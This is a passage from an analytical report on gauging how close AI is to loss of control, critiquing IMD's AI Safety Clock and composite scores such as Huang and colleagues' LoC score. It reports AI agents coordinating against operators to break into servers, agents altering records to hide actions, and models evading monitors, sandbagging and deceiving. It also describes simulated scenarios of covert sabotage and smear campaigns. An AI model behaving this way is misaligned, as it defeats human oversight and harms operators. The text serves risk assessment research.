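News-based databases have a different bias, because journalists rarely write about an agent that ignored a programmer's instructions. The AI Incident Database covers AI harms of every kind, but it added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), fewer than the observatory found in July alone. The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. In the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, AI incidents appear to be getting more media attention, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news.

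The most serious gap is the incidents that nobody notices. Two monitors that search the same logs independently can give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose one finds 60 incidents, the other finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second monitor caught 20% of the first one's incidents (12 of 60). If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 suggest a total of about 200 (40 ÷ 0.2). Together the monitors found 88, so they missed about 112. This estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same incidents, as they would with a system that hides its actions well.

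### Would warnings come first?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems accumulate influence over social and economic decisions. The *Q&A* borrows Ernest Hemingway's description of how a man goes bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." A gradual change gives people time to react only if someone can see it, and Tkeshelashvili says in the interview that the most dangerous scenario is a loss too gradual for anyone to notice.

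The researcher Paul Christiano has described two possibilities. AI systems that seek influence could slowly become so embedded that people can no longer compete with them, or the same slow build-up could end in an abrupt breakdown from which people can't recover.

The July intrusion supports the view that warnings come before serious incidents. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May, 60 days before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the June alert came 14 days before they did. But people saw some of these signs and carried on testing. A warning is useful only if someone recognises it and has the authority to stop the work.

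The same incident also shows how suddenly things can change once conditions allow. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up, but the new one got through. When a new message board appeared on 8 July, more than 50 agents found it within hours, and the break-in followed three days later. Wijk and colleagues judge that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached the group's milestones alone. Tests of single agents would therefore have given little warning of what the group could do.

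A small change can also reverse a process. In the earlier example of copies spreading, every copy makes one more in each round, and defenders then remove a share of them all. If they remove 51%, the number of copies shrinks by 2% a round, and 13% are left after 100 rounds. If they remove 49%, the number grows by 2% a round and is seven times as large after 100 rounds. An assessor tracking the removal rate would see a drop of two percentage points, which looks like noise. People would have months to notice the growth at one round a day, but about four days at one an hour.

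The strongest reason to doubt that warnings would come is that AI systems might deliberately hide their actions. If they become inclined to hide them before they are good at it, people will catch clumsy attempts first, but if the skill comes first, hiding could begin without any visible failures. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the inclination is coming before the skill. The agents that altered their records did so on a small scale and showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning, where investigators could read what they intended.

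This evidence is biased, because only failed attempts at hiding can become known. Searching records that raised no alarm would help correct the bias. Anthropic's review searched such records, and the earliest case it found dated from April, about three months before. If such searches keep finding only crude cases, that will be better evidence that warnings come first than any number of incidents that came to light on their own.

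## Combining indicators by expert judgement

Assessors who have measured capability, autonomy, physical integration, propensity and incidents still have to decide what the results mean together. They can compute a score by a stated rule, or ask experts to weigh all the evidence and give one answer. Experts can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when choosing the indicators, but outsiders may not be able to check how the experts reached their answer.

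The AI Safety Clock, which IMD launched in September 2024, is an example of this approach. It is modelled on the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents global catastrophe.

### What midnight stands for

The clock is about what IMD calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, or UAGI. IMD uses the term for AI systems that act on their own, with no person supervising them, and that might do serious harm. Its dial runs from 11 pm to midnight, as IMD (2024) explained in its first update. Midnight roughly corresponds to the danger level.

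IMD's descriptions of midnight differ. Its launch statement (IMD, 2024) called it the point when UAGI could inflict significant harm on humanity. Michael Wade, the professor who created the clock, wrote in TIME the following month that midnight was a tipping point where UAGI could bring about existential risks. A year later, IMD (2025) described it as the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. A severe cyberattack might meet the first description but not the second, and a system that nobody could stop might meet the third before it had harmed anyone. The watch-trade magazine Europa Star wrote in *Nuclear apocalypse or AI apocalypse?* (2024) that nobody knows what would happen if the clock struck midnight.

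The definition of UAGI varies too. The short version above could cover many agents already in use. A longer one on the same website also requires broad cognitive ability and the ability to act physically, though whether the physical ability is necessary is disputed.

IMD sets the clock by assessing AI's sophistication, autonomy and execution (its ability to act on the world). It uses a proprietary dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. It also assesses laws, voluntary guidelines and AI companies' safety policies. It weights guidelines differently from binding rules but includes them because they often shape later laws.

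### The readings so far

| Date | Minutes to midnight | IMD's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models; early signs of AI agents; limited effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | Breakthroughs in agents; open-source models; competition over AI chips; AI companies' closer ties with the military; lack of unified regulation |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open models such as DeepSeek; more autonomous agents; huge US and Chinese investment; US deregulation; companies putting rapid commercialisation ahead of safety |
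| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models; companies using agents on a large scale; AI in weapons and cyberwarfare; humanoid robots; a US plan to put AI into critical infrastructure |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four leading models in 25 days; agents in mainstream business software; AI in robots, infrastructure and the military; EU and US regulation moving in opposite directions |

IMD's website still showed 18 minutes in September 2026, and IMD does not appear to have announced a new reading since.

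In March, IMD wrote that the clock's next move would probably depend on whether "certain thresholds are crossed". One of the signals it said to watch was leading models starting to coordinate with other AI systems. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together, seems to fit that signal, yet the clock had not moved by September. IMD may have judged that the incident fell short of its threshold, or it may not have reassessed the clock. Outsiders can't tell which, because the March article didn't specify how much coordination would count. If IMD published the date of its last review next to the reading, readers would at least know whether 18 minutes was a fresh judgement.

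### Could another team get the same reading?

To reproduce the March reading, a second team would need the list of sources, the dashboard's output, the weight of each dimension and the rule for converting them into minutes. IMD publishes its reasons and the number of sources, but none of these four things. The second team might therefore agree with every reason in the table and still set the clock at 12 minutes or 25.

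The weights alone could make a large difference to the dial's position. Suppose experts score sophistication at 90 out of 100, autonomy at 70 and execution at 40, and use the weighted average to set the dial.

| Weights for sophistication, autonomy and execution | Average score | Minutes to midnight |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 66.7 | 20 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 72.5 | 16.5 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 60 | 24 |

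All three rows use the same evidence, but their readings differ by up to 7.5 minutes, nearly twice the largest move IMD has made.

The number of news feeds is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. If 300 feeds repeat one company's announcement, they are effectively one source. News also overrepresents product launches, and if people checked an agent's work less often but nobody published this, no feed would include it.

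Expert judgement lets IMD use evidence that its three dimensions leave out, such as evidence about propensity. Its December 2024 update discussed tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to deceive people and get around oversight. Readers can't tell whether, or how far, these tests moved the clock's hand. The March 2026 article similarly covers job cuts and chip deals without explaining whether they affected the reading.

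### What one minute means

Wade wrote in 2024 that the world was "about halfway there", which matches the 31 of 60 minutes that had passed on the clock. By the same reasoning, it was 70% of the way there in March 2026. But these fractions are meaningful only if the starting point and the distance are defined, and IMD doesn't explain what 11 pm represents.

All five readings fit two different scales of risk. If every minute added the same amount of risk, starting from zero at 11 pm, risk would have risen by 35% between the first reading and the fifth (42 ÷ 31 = 1.35). If every minute instead multiplied the risk by 1.2, it would have risen more than sevenfold (1.2¹¹ = 7.4).

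The Indonesian magazine InfoKomputer reports that Wade distinguishes four phases of risk: low, medium, high and critical. When the clock launched, he said the world was moving from medium to high. If each phase covered a quarter of the dial, the high phase would start at 30 minutes and the critical phase at 15. That would fit the first reading of 29, but it is only a guess, because IMD's explanations of the clock don't give boundaries for the phases. Publishing them would make the readings easier to interpret.

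Without a defined unit, it makes no sense to project when the clock will reach midnight. The hand moved 11 minutes in the 18 months to March 2026, or 0.61 minutes a month. At that pace it would cover the remaining 18 minutes in about 29 months and reach midnight in August 2028. Other periods give very different dates:

| Readings used | Pace | Projected midnight |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2025 | 5 minutes in 5 months | February 2027 |
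| September 2024 to March 2026 | 11 minutes in 18 months | August 2028 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 2 minutes in 6 months | September 2030 |

Even if the three dates agreed, they would not be forecasts, because IMD's experts decide where to put the clock's hand and nothing requires them to keep moving it at the same pace. The clock's steps may also be unequal, like those on a ten-point pain scale. A patient whose pain rating rises from 4 to 6 in one week will not necessarily reach 10 two weeks later.

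It is also hard to see what observation could show a reading to be wrong. If the clock reached midnight and no harm followed, IMD could reply that midnight is only when UAGI *could* do harm. A catastrophe while the clock stood at 18 minutes to midnight would count against the reading, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use. If AI progress stalled for two years, leaving the clock where it was and moving it back would both be consistent with what IMD has published.

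### Hazards and safeguards on one dial

Regulation affects the clock's reading, as does technology. In *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade wrote that the clock moves away from midnight whenever governments put meaningful guardrails in place. He said the EU's AI Act had helped push it back and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill had moved it closer. The veto may have lowered expectations of future protection, but it left the law unchanged, and AI systems were no more capable or less supervised the next day. The published reading was also still 29 minutes to midnight when Wade wrote this.

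Because hazards and safeguards share one dial, very different events can produce the same movement. A new law and the withdrawal of the most capable model could each move the hand back by two minutes, though a later government could repeal the law and another company could release an equally capable model. A move towards midnight is just as ambiguous. In this invented example, positive numbers are minutes towards midnight:

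| What happened | Effect of hazards | Effect of safeguards | Overall move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger models and strict new laws | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Slightly stronger models and no new laws | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| No change in models, but a government repeals a law | 0 | +2 | +2 |

In the first case, safety depends heavily on whether the new laws work, while in the third, restoring the old law might be enough. A reader who sees only that the clock moved two minutes can't tell these cases apart. IMD's March 2026 reading has this problem because the EU had begun enforcing its AI Act while the US government was pressing AI companies to remove safeguards.

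IMD could avoid the ambiguity by giving separate readings for hazards and safeguards. It should base the safeguards reading on evidence that safeguards work, such as inspections and shutdown drills, and not just on whether laws have passed. IMD acknowledges that regulation "is only as effective as its implementation", and that a human in the loop can fail through error, bias or over-reliance on the AI.

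### IMD's defence and the Doomsday Clock

IMD replies that the clock communicates trends and does not predict when anything will happen. "Attempting to predict UAGI is like placing a bet on the lottery," IMD writes on its website, adding that there may be no ticket. IMD presents the numbers as a way to start discussions and warns against treating them as definitive.

This answers the objection about projecting a date for midnight. It answers the others less convincingly, because readings need a consistent standard even to show a trend. If experts became more anxious between two readings, or gave military news more weight the second time, the hand would move without any change in the risk. IMD has also made stronger claims for the clock. Wade described the first reading as "a measure of just how close we are" to the tipping point and as "based on hard data". IMD's website calls most experts'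 predictions speculative and says the clock is more rigorous.

Some of those predictions are easier to interpret than the clock. IMD cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation. That estimate specifies an event, a period and a condition, though it may be badly wrong.

The Doomsday Clock has the same problem with units. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a group of scientists and policy experts, has set it since 1947. The Bulletin started it at seven minutes to midnight and moved it back to 17 after the Cold War, according to Tech.co. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it forward four seconds, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). A four-second move would have been barely visible when the clock stood at 17 minutes. The size of a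 step seems to depend partly on how close the clock already is to midnight, which is another reason not to extend the readings in a straight line.

The two clocks can't be compared either, because the Doomsday Clock covers nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses AI as one of several disruptive technologies. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, said its purpose is to start a global conversation, in a press release that the Aldinga Village Voice reprinted. IMD defends its own clock in a similar way.

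The Doomsday Clock does have a more visible process. A standing Science and Security Board sets it every year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates, according to a Bulletin press release reprinted by ZNetwork. Shortly after IMD's clock appeared, Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* argued that it lacked comparable scientific backing. Gizmodo also objected that Wade's post depended on funding from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi development project NEOM. The funding doesn't show that any reading is wrong, but the expertise and interests of the people who set a clock matter more when readers can't check their method. Gizmodo's broader argument, that fear of AI escaping control is another kind of hype, looks weaker after the incidents of 2026.

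### Making expert judgement more accountable

A panel could keep the flexibility of expert judgement and still let others check its work. It would first replace midnight with a defined event and a date, such as "by the end of 2030, an AI system operates outside human control and people fail to stop it within 30 days". MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* describes research that also sets a time limit, focusing on harm in the next five years.

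Each expert then writes down a probability and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's. IMD's website also recommends independent assessments, which helps because separate errors partly cancel out. Suppose nine experts' estimates are typically off by six percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only two (6 ÷ √9). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone has read the same news, the average is off by about 4.5. Adding hundreds more experts with the same correlation would only reduce this to about 4.2, so a panel gains more from members with different information than from size.

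After the first round, the experts exchange reasons and privately revise their estimates. RAND researchers developed a procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. It lets experts correct factual mistakes without just following the most senior person.

The panel should choose its rule for combining estimates before seeing them. If five experts answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 5% but the mean is 12%, so a panel that chose the rule afterwards could more than double its headline figure, or halve it. The panel should also publish all five estimates with the reasons for them, because the expert who answered 40% may have seen something that the others missed.

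Nobody can score the estimate for 2030 until then, so the panel also needs questions that it can settle sooner. IMD's own signals would be a good starting point:

| IMD's signal | A question with a clear answer |
|---|---|
| Agents operating continuously across organisations with minimal oversight | By the end of 2027, will a company report that its agents worked across three or more organisations for 30 days, with people approving fewer than 1% of their actions? |
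| Models coordinating with other AI systems | By the end of 2027, will outside investigators report another case in which at least 100 agents coordinated against their operator's instructions? |
| AI's growing role in critical infrastructure | By the end of 2027, will a national grid operator confirm that a general-purpose AI can change equipment settings without approval? |

The Brier score measures how close each forecast came once the outcomes are known. For each question, it is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose only the first of three events happens. An expert who answered 70%, 40% and 10% would have an average score of (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.09. One who answered 95%, 80% and 30% would score about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering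 50% every time. Three questions are too few to separate skill from luck, so a panel would need to answer dozens.

Success on these questions would show that an expert understands how AI is developing, but not whether they understand how each development affects the chance of losing control. Experts can make their view of those effects explicit by recording in advance how each answer would change their main estimate. Suppose an expert puts the chance of loss of control by 2030 at 5%, and the chance of another coordinated incident by the end of 2027 at 40%. If such an incident would raise the main estimate to 8%, its absence would have to lower it to 3%, because 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%. An expert who would go up to 8% after an incident but stay at 5% without one is inconsistent, because those two figures imply a current estimate of 6.2%.

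## Combining indicators by formula

A formula is easier to check than a panel's judgement because anyone with the same measurements can repeat the calculation. But every formula assumes something about how the factors work together, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

In a hypothetical example, assessors score two AI systems from 0 to 1 on capability, autonomy and physical integration. System A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so it is very capable and acts with little supervision but can barely affect the physical world. System B scores 0.6 on all three.

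| Rule | A | B | More worrying system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Product | 0.072 | 0.216 | B, by a factor of three |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

### What each rule assumes

Averaging the factors treats them as substitutes, so a system's high capability can make up for its lack of physical reach. Multiplying them treats each one as necessary, because a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. Taking the minimum also treats each one as necessary, but the score then depends only on the weakest factor. Taking the maximum treats one strong factor as enough.

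Published scores for AI systems combine indicators in different ways. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents while they run, averages them. Assessors give an agent 0 to 3 points on each of 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (such as whether it remembers earlier sessions). The average is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an agent with full marks for autonomy and none for the rest scores 0.33, the same as an agent with a third of the marks in each group.

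*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the factors and then takes a root to return to the original scale. For A and B, the cube roots of the products are 0.42 and 0.60. One AI provider's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. Because that scale starts at 1, a low factor can reduce the score but never bring it to zero.

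The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, shows how much the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean matters. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 6 on all four, but its geometric mean is 2.14, while the second country's is 6. If the first country raises one of its scores from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while a one-point gain raises the second country's by only 4%.

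Likewise, doubling A's physical integration from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its product, but raising its capability from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 would add only 11%. An assessor who multiplies the factors is therefore claiming that the weakest one deserves the most attention.

An average also assumes that the factors don't reinforce one another. The handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together did much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Capability and autonomy may well interact this way, since an unsupervised agent can do little harm if it is incompetent.

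The right rule depends on the scenario. A system that spreads across rented computers needs capability and autonomy but no robots, so the formula should leave out physical integration. Multiplying the other two scores gives 0.72 for A and 0.36 for B, which makes A more worrying. In a scenario where machines have to maintain power stations without people, physical integration is necessary and B is more worrying.

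An assessor can cover several scenarios by taking the minimum indicator score within each one and then the maximum across them, because every condition of a scenario has to hold but one scenario is enough for disaster. Suppose the network scenario needs capability and autonomy, and a failure in critical infrastructure needs autonomy and physical integration. System A scores 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so its overall score is 0.8. System B scores 0.6 for both. The scenario scores are also worth reporting because they show that A and B need different safeguards.

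### Putting measurements on one scale

Time horizons are measured in hours, refusal rates in percentages and permissions in counts, so assessors must convert them to a common scale before averaging them. Min-max scaling, a common method, gives the lowest-scoring system in a group 0 and the highest 1, and places the others proportionally in between.

The result depends on the scale and on which systems are in the group. If horizons in a group run from 1 minute to 40 hours, a system with a 16-hour horizon scores 0.40 on a linear scale and 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Adding a model with a 160-hour horizon lowers the system's linear score from 0.40 to 0.10, although its capability hasn't changed.

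Ranking the systems has the same weakness, because the order can stay the same while every system becomes more dangerous. An assessor who wants to measure closeness to loss of control should fix the two ends of the scale in advance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* recommends this for its own index, with a well-tuned single agent at the bottom and a team of experts or the limit of the test at the top.

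Products are less sensitive to units, because converting hours to minutes multiplies every system's product by 60 and leaves their order unchanged. But multiplying indicators only makes sense if a zero on each one means none of what it measures. A z-score measures how far a system is above or below the group's average, and is negative for about half the group. Multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one, so a system far below average on two factors would look dangerous.

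### Weights and double counting

Weighting the indicators equally is itself a choice, and as with the IMD clock, changing the weights can change the result. If capability counts for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each, A's average rises to 0.675, above B's 0.6. If physical integration counts for half instead, A's average falls to 0.475.

The OECD handbook tested this on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures such as patents and internet access. Among 23 countries, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second when the weights came from experts comparing pairs of indicators. With equal weights but a geometric mean instead of an average, it ranked sixteenth, probably because it scored very low on internet access and royalties.

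Asking experts how important each factor is may not produce suitable weights, because the weights in an average determine how much a change in one factor offsets a change in another. If capability has a weight of 50% and autonomy 25%, a rise of 0.1 in capability cancels a fall of 0.2 in autonomy. An expert could call capability twice as important and still reject that trade-off. It is better to ask experts directly how large a fall in autonomy would offset a given rise in capability.

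Double counting also changes the weights. If an assessor averages five indicators and three of them mostly reflect coding skill, coding skill makes up 60% of the score, whatever the assessor intended. The effect compounds when indicators are multiplied. If better coding raises two of three factors by 20% each, the product rises by 44%.

A high correlation doesn't prove that an indicator is redundant. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may capture different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, time horizons and self-replication rates probably rise together, but an assessor would still want to know if self-replication jumped on its own. Both indicators can stay in the assessment if they share one weight.

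### How Huang and colleagues compute the LoC score

Huang and colleagues apply the product rule to loss of control. They drew on theories in criminology and psychology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. Their loss-of-control (LoC) score is

LoC = *M* × *C* × *E*

where *M* is misaligned motive, *C* is harm-enabling capability and *E* is monitoring evasion. The calculation starts with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. Averaging the tasks for each aspect gives 13 aspect scores, and averaging the aspects within each factor gives *M*, *C* and *E*.

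The aspect scores below are invented, but the structure is the one Huang and colleagues use.

| Factor | Tasks | Aspect scores | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | 10 | Curiosity 0.2, self-preservation 0.3, power-seeking 0.3, pro-AI bias 0.5, sycophancy 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Harm-enabling capability | 8 | Autonomy 0.6, cyber capability 0.5, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats 0.7 | 0.60 |
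| Monitoring evasion | 11 | Situational awareness 0.7, sandbagging 0.2, deception 0.5, persuasion 0.4, sabotage 0.2 | 0.40 |

The LoC score is 0.36 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 0.086. The 13 real models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. All of them are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so this range doesn't describe the leading models of December 2026.

The averages do not weight tasks by their relevance to loss of control. Capability has three aspects, so knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats makes up a third of *C*. Self-replication is one of two tasks under autonomy, so it makes up only a sixth, although it is much closer to what an escaping system would have to do. If the self-replication score of the model in the table doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, *C* would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 and the LoC score would rise by only 11%.

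The zero point is also a problem, because a model with no preference for AI still scores about 0.5 on one of the two pro-AI bias tasks. This adds 0.5 ÷ 2 ÷ 5, or 0.05, to *M*. For the model in the table, removing that 0.05 would lower *M* from 0.36 to 0.31 and the LoC score by 14%, without any change in the model's behaviour.

### How well the score predicts simulated failures

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 400 simulated cases. They wrote five scenarios for each of four risk areas, and 20 versions of each that differed only in surface details. A case counted as a failure if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitor did not detect it.

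Each scenario also has a specific LoC score, calculated from the one aspect of each factor that the scenario was built on. In one scenario, an agent that is supposed to fine-tune a model secretly trains it on harmful data, which combines power-seeking, autonomy and sabotage. The model in the table above would score 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036. In another, a public-relations agent runs a smear campaign through a second agent to hide where it came from, which combines sycophancy, autonomy and deception. The same model would score 0.15 in that scenario, about four times as high.

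| What they compared | Data points | Correlation | Share of variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score and average failure rate | 13 models | 0.84 | 71% |
| Scenario score and failure rate, all areas | 260 model-scenario pairs | 0.57 | 32% |
| Autonomous misevolution (an agent changes or extends its own abilities without permission) | 65 pairs | 0.51 | 26% |
| Malicious competition (an agent undermines rival programs) | 65 pairs | 0.55 | 30% |
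| Covert scheming (an agent pursues a hidden aim behind compliant output) | 65 pairs | 0.62 | 38% |
| Cooperative subversion (agents get around restrictions together) | 65 pairs | 0.64 | 41% |

The score therefore predicts which models fail often better than it predicts which scenarios a given model will fail. Some of this difference is due to noise, because a 30% failure rate measured on 20 cases is typically off by about ten percentage points, while an average over 400 cases is much steadier.

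The headline correlation of 0.84 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. The standard method, Fisher's transformation, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. At the lower end, the score would account for about 29% of the variance in failure rates instead of 71%. The method also assumes that the models are independent, but five of the 13 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If those five carried only as much information as one model, the interval would widen to about 0.40 to 0.97.

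The predictor and the outcome also overlap. The sabotage tasks measure how often a model completes a risky task without a monitor noticing, which is close to the definition of a failure in the simulations. The OECD handbook advises removing any component that an index shares with the variable it is supposed to predict. Recomputing the correlation without the sabotage tasks would show how much of it comes from the overlap.

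Some scenarios include instructions to carry out the bad behaviour. Besides the prompts described earlier, one told an agent it needed to get access to a restricted database through a more privileged agent within ten minutes. Models that readily follow harmful instructions would fail such scenarios and would probably also score high on several of the 29 tasks, so the correlation may partly reflect obedience. Rerunning the scenarios with neutral instructions would test this, because the correlation should shrink if obedience contributes to it.

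GPT-4.1, an older model, was both the monitor and the judge that decided whether harmful behaviour had occurred. The judge had more to work with, including a list of suspicious actions to look for, a full log and access to the test environment. But the two may miss the same things. If a model completed the harmful objective in 50 of 100 cases and the monitor missed 30 of them, the true failure rate would be 30%. If the judge also missed ten of those 30, the measured rate would be 20%, and the data would leave out the most skilfully concealed cases.

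Huang and colleagues don't report how well a simpler rule would have predicted failures. An average of the three factors, or monitoring evasion alone, might have done about as well as the product. The validation supports the claim that these tests together provide useful information, but it doesn't show that multiplying is the right way to combine them. A stronger test would be to publish the scores of new models under several rules before anyone runs the scenarios.

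### Why a low score need not mean a distant danger

Multiplying numbers below 1 gives a smaller number, so a model that scores 0.5 on all three factors has a LoC score of only 0.125. That looks close to the bottom of the scale, although the model is halfway up on every factor. Three equal factors of about 0.39 to 0.55 would produce the reported range of 0.06 to 0.17. Taking the cube root of the score, which gives the geometric mean of the factors, would put it back on the same scale as the factors without changing the order of the models.

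The score also climbs faster as the factors rise. If all three grow by 0.1 a year from 0.5, the score goes from 0.125 to 0.216, then 0.343, then 0.512. It roughly quadruples in three years, while each factor rises by only 60%.

The LoC score is not a probability either. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, almost twice the highest LoC score of any model. Even if the three factors were probabilities, the three conditions would have to be independent for the product to equal the chance that all of them hold.

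Huang and colleagues describe the scores as below a level that may enable loss of control, but they don't define that level. Without a definition, a reader can tell that a model scoring 0.17 ranks above one scoring 0.06, but not whether either is close to that level.

Averaging within each factor can hide an extreme score. A model that scores 1.0 for sabotage and 0.25 for the other four evasion aspects has an *E* of 0.40, the same as a model that scores 0.40 on all five. Yet a model may need only one good way of defeating a monitor, just as it may need only one motive. For the model in the table, using the highest aspect in each factor would give 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.245, nearly three times its LoC score. That figure is too high, because the model's highest evasion aspect is situational awareness, and noticing a monitor doesn't defeat it. Using its deception score instead gives 0.175, still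 twice the LoC score. The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be an overestimate, so it is better to report the maximum alongside the average than instead of it.

A more basic objection is that a system needs no motive of its own if a person releases it deliberately. A model with *M* at 0.01 and the other factors at 0.9 would score 0.008, far below every model in the study. An assessor can cover deliberate release with a second score that leaves out *M*, which would be 0.81 for this model.

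The paper acknowledges some of these problems. It says that multiplication reflects the need for all three factors together but does not capture their finer interactions, and that contained simulations cannot replace more realistic ones. It also says that the tasks will need updating as AI systems gain tools and work in groups.

The case for the method is mainly practical. Short, targeted tests cost less than long simulations, so a score that predicts simulated failures helps evaluators decide which systems and scenarios to examine first. Developers and researchers can replace individual tasks as AI changes without discarding the framework. The score also reflects differences that a capability ranking would miss, such as the one between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are good reasons to use the score for setting priorities, which requires only a roughly correct ranking, but judging how close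 a model is to loss of control requires much more.

### How errors grow when factors are multiplied

If all three factors are 20% too high, their product is 73% too high, because 1.2³ = 1.728. The table compares the product of three equal factors with their average.

| Error in the factors | Error in the average | Error in the product |
|---|---|---|
| One factor 20% too high | 7% too high | 20% too high |
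| All three 20% too high | 20% too high | 73% too high |
| All three 20% too low | 20% too low | 49% too low |
| Independent errors, typically 20% each | Typically 12% | Typically 35% |

A model with a measured LoC score of 0.10 could have a true score of about 0.06 if every factor was measured 20% too high, or 0.20 if every factor was measured 20% too low. That range is wider than the range of scores across the 13 models.

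The same error could plausibly affect several indicators. A model that recognises tests may hide both its motives and its abilities, and testers who set up a model poorly may underestimate its skill at both cyberattack and evading monitors. An error that affects every model equally changes their distance from any fixed level but not their order. Errors that differ between models can also change the order. Taking the cube root shrinks the percentages but doesn't change the uncertainty about the order.

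The OECD handbook recommends varying all the uncertain choices at once. An assessor would draw each task score at random from its margin of error, pick a set of weights and a combination rule from those that seem reasonable, compute the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The assessor could then report, for example, that B came out more dangerous than A in 70% of the runs. The assessor can also check which choice affects the results most. If it is the combination rule, more precise tests won't help much, and the assessor should first settle which conditions are necessary.

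### One score or a profile

Indicators can be combined into a single score or listed separately as a profile. The handbook describes a long-running dispute over which is better. Supporters of a single score argue that it captures something real and attracts attention from the press and policymakers. Opponents prefer to list the indicators separately because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

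If one system scores at least as high as another on every indicator, it will never rank lower, whether the formula is an average, a product, a minimum or a maximum. Assessors should look for such cases first, because they can rank the two systems without defending a formula. This does not work for A and B, because A scores higher on two factors and B scores higher on one.

A single score can mislead when systems have mixed results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built an index that scores models' safety from 0 to 100 (higher is better) in four areas, including loss of control. In one dashboard view, xAI scores 59.6 overall and Z.ai 59.3. Z.ai is ahead on loss of control, by 65.0 to 60.2, while xAI leads by ten points on cyberattack. Someone concerned with loss of control would therefore choose Z.ai, even though xAI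 has the slightly higher total.

The dashboard also lets users switch from an average score to a worst-case score. The worst-case score counts only a model's least safe response to each test item across several rewordings and a simulated deployment. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. Across 18 models, the worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Some of that drop is due to chance. If a model responds safely 95% of the time, independently in each of five versions of an item, all five responses will be safe only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

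A third setting controls how much capability counts:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight that the user chooses. The combined score depends only on the model's behaviour when *w* is 0, and only on its lack of capability when *w* is 1. Suppose a capable, well-behaved model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker, less well-behaved one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20. At *w* = 0 the first looks safer, by 80 to 60, but at *w* = 0.5 the second does, by 69 to 57. The order flips at a weight of about 0.29. Publishing that weight would be more informative than publishing either ranking, because readers could judge whether capability deserves more or less weight than that.

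Profiles have their own drawbacks. Readers can pick whichever number suits them, and a long list produces false signals. If each of 13 indicators has a 5% chance of appearing to change when nothing has happened, and their errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will appear to change. A score that combines them is steadier, as long as the errors partly cancel out.

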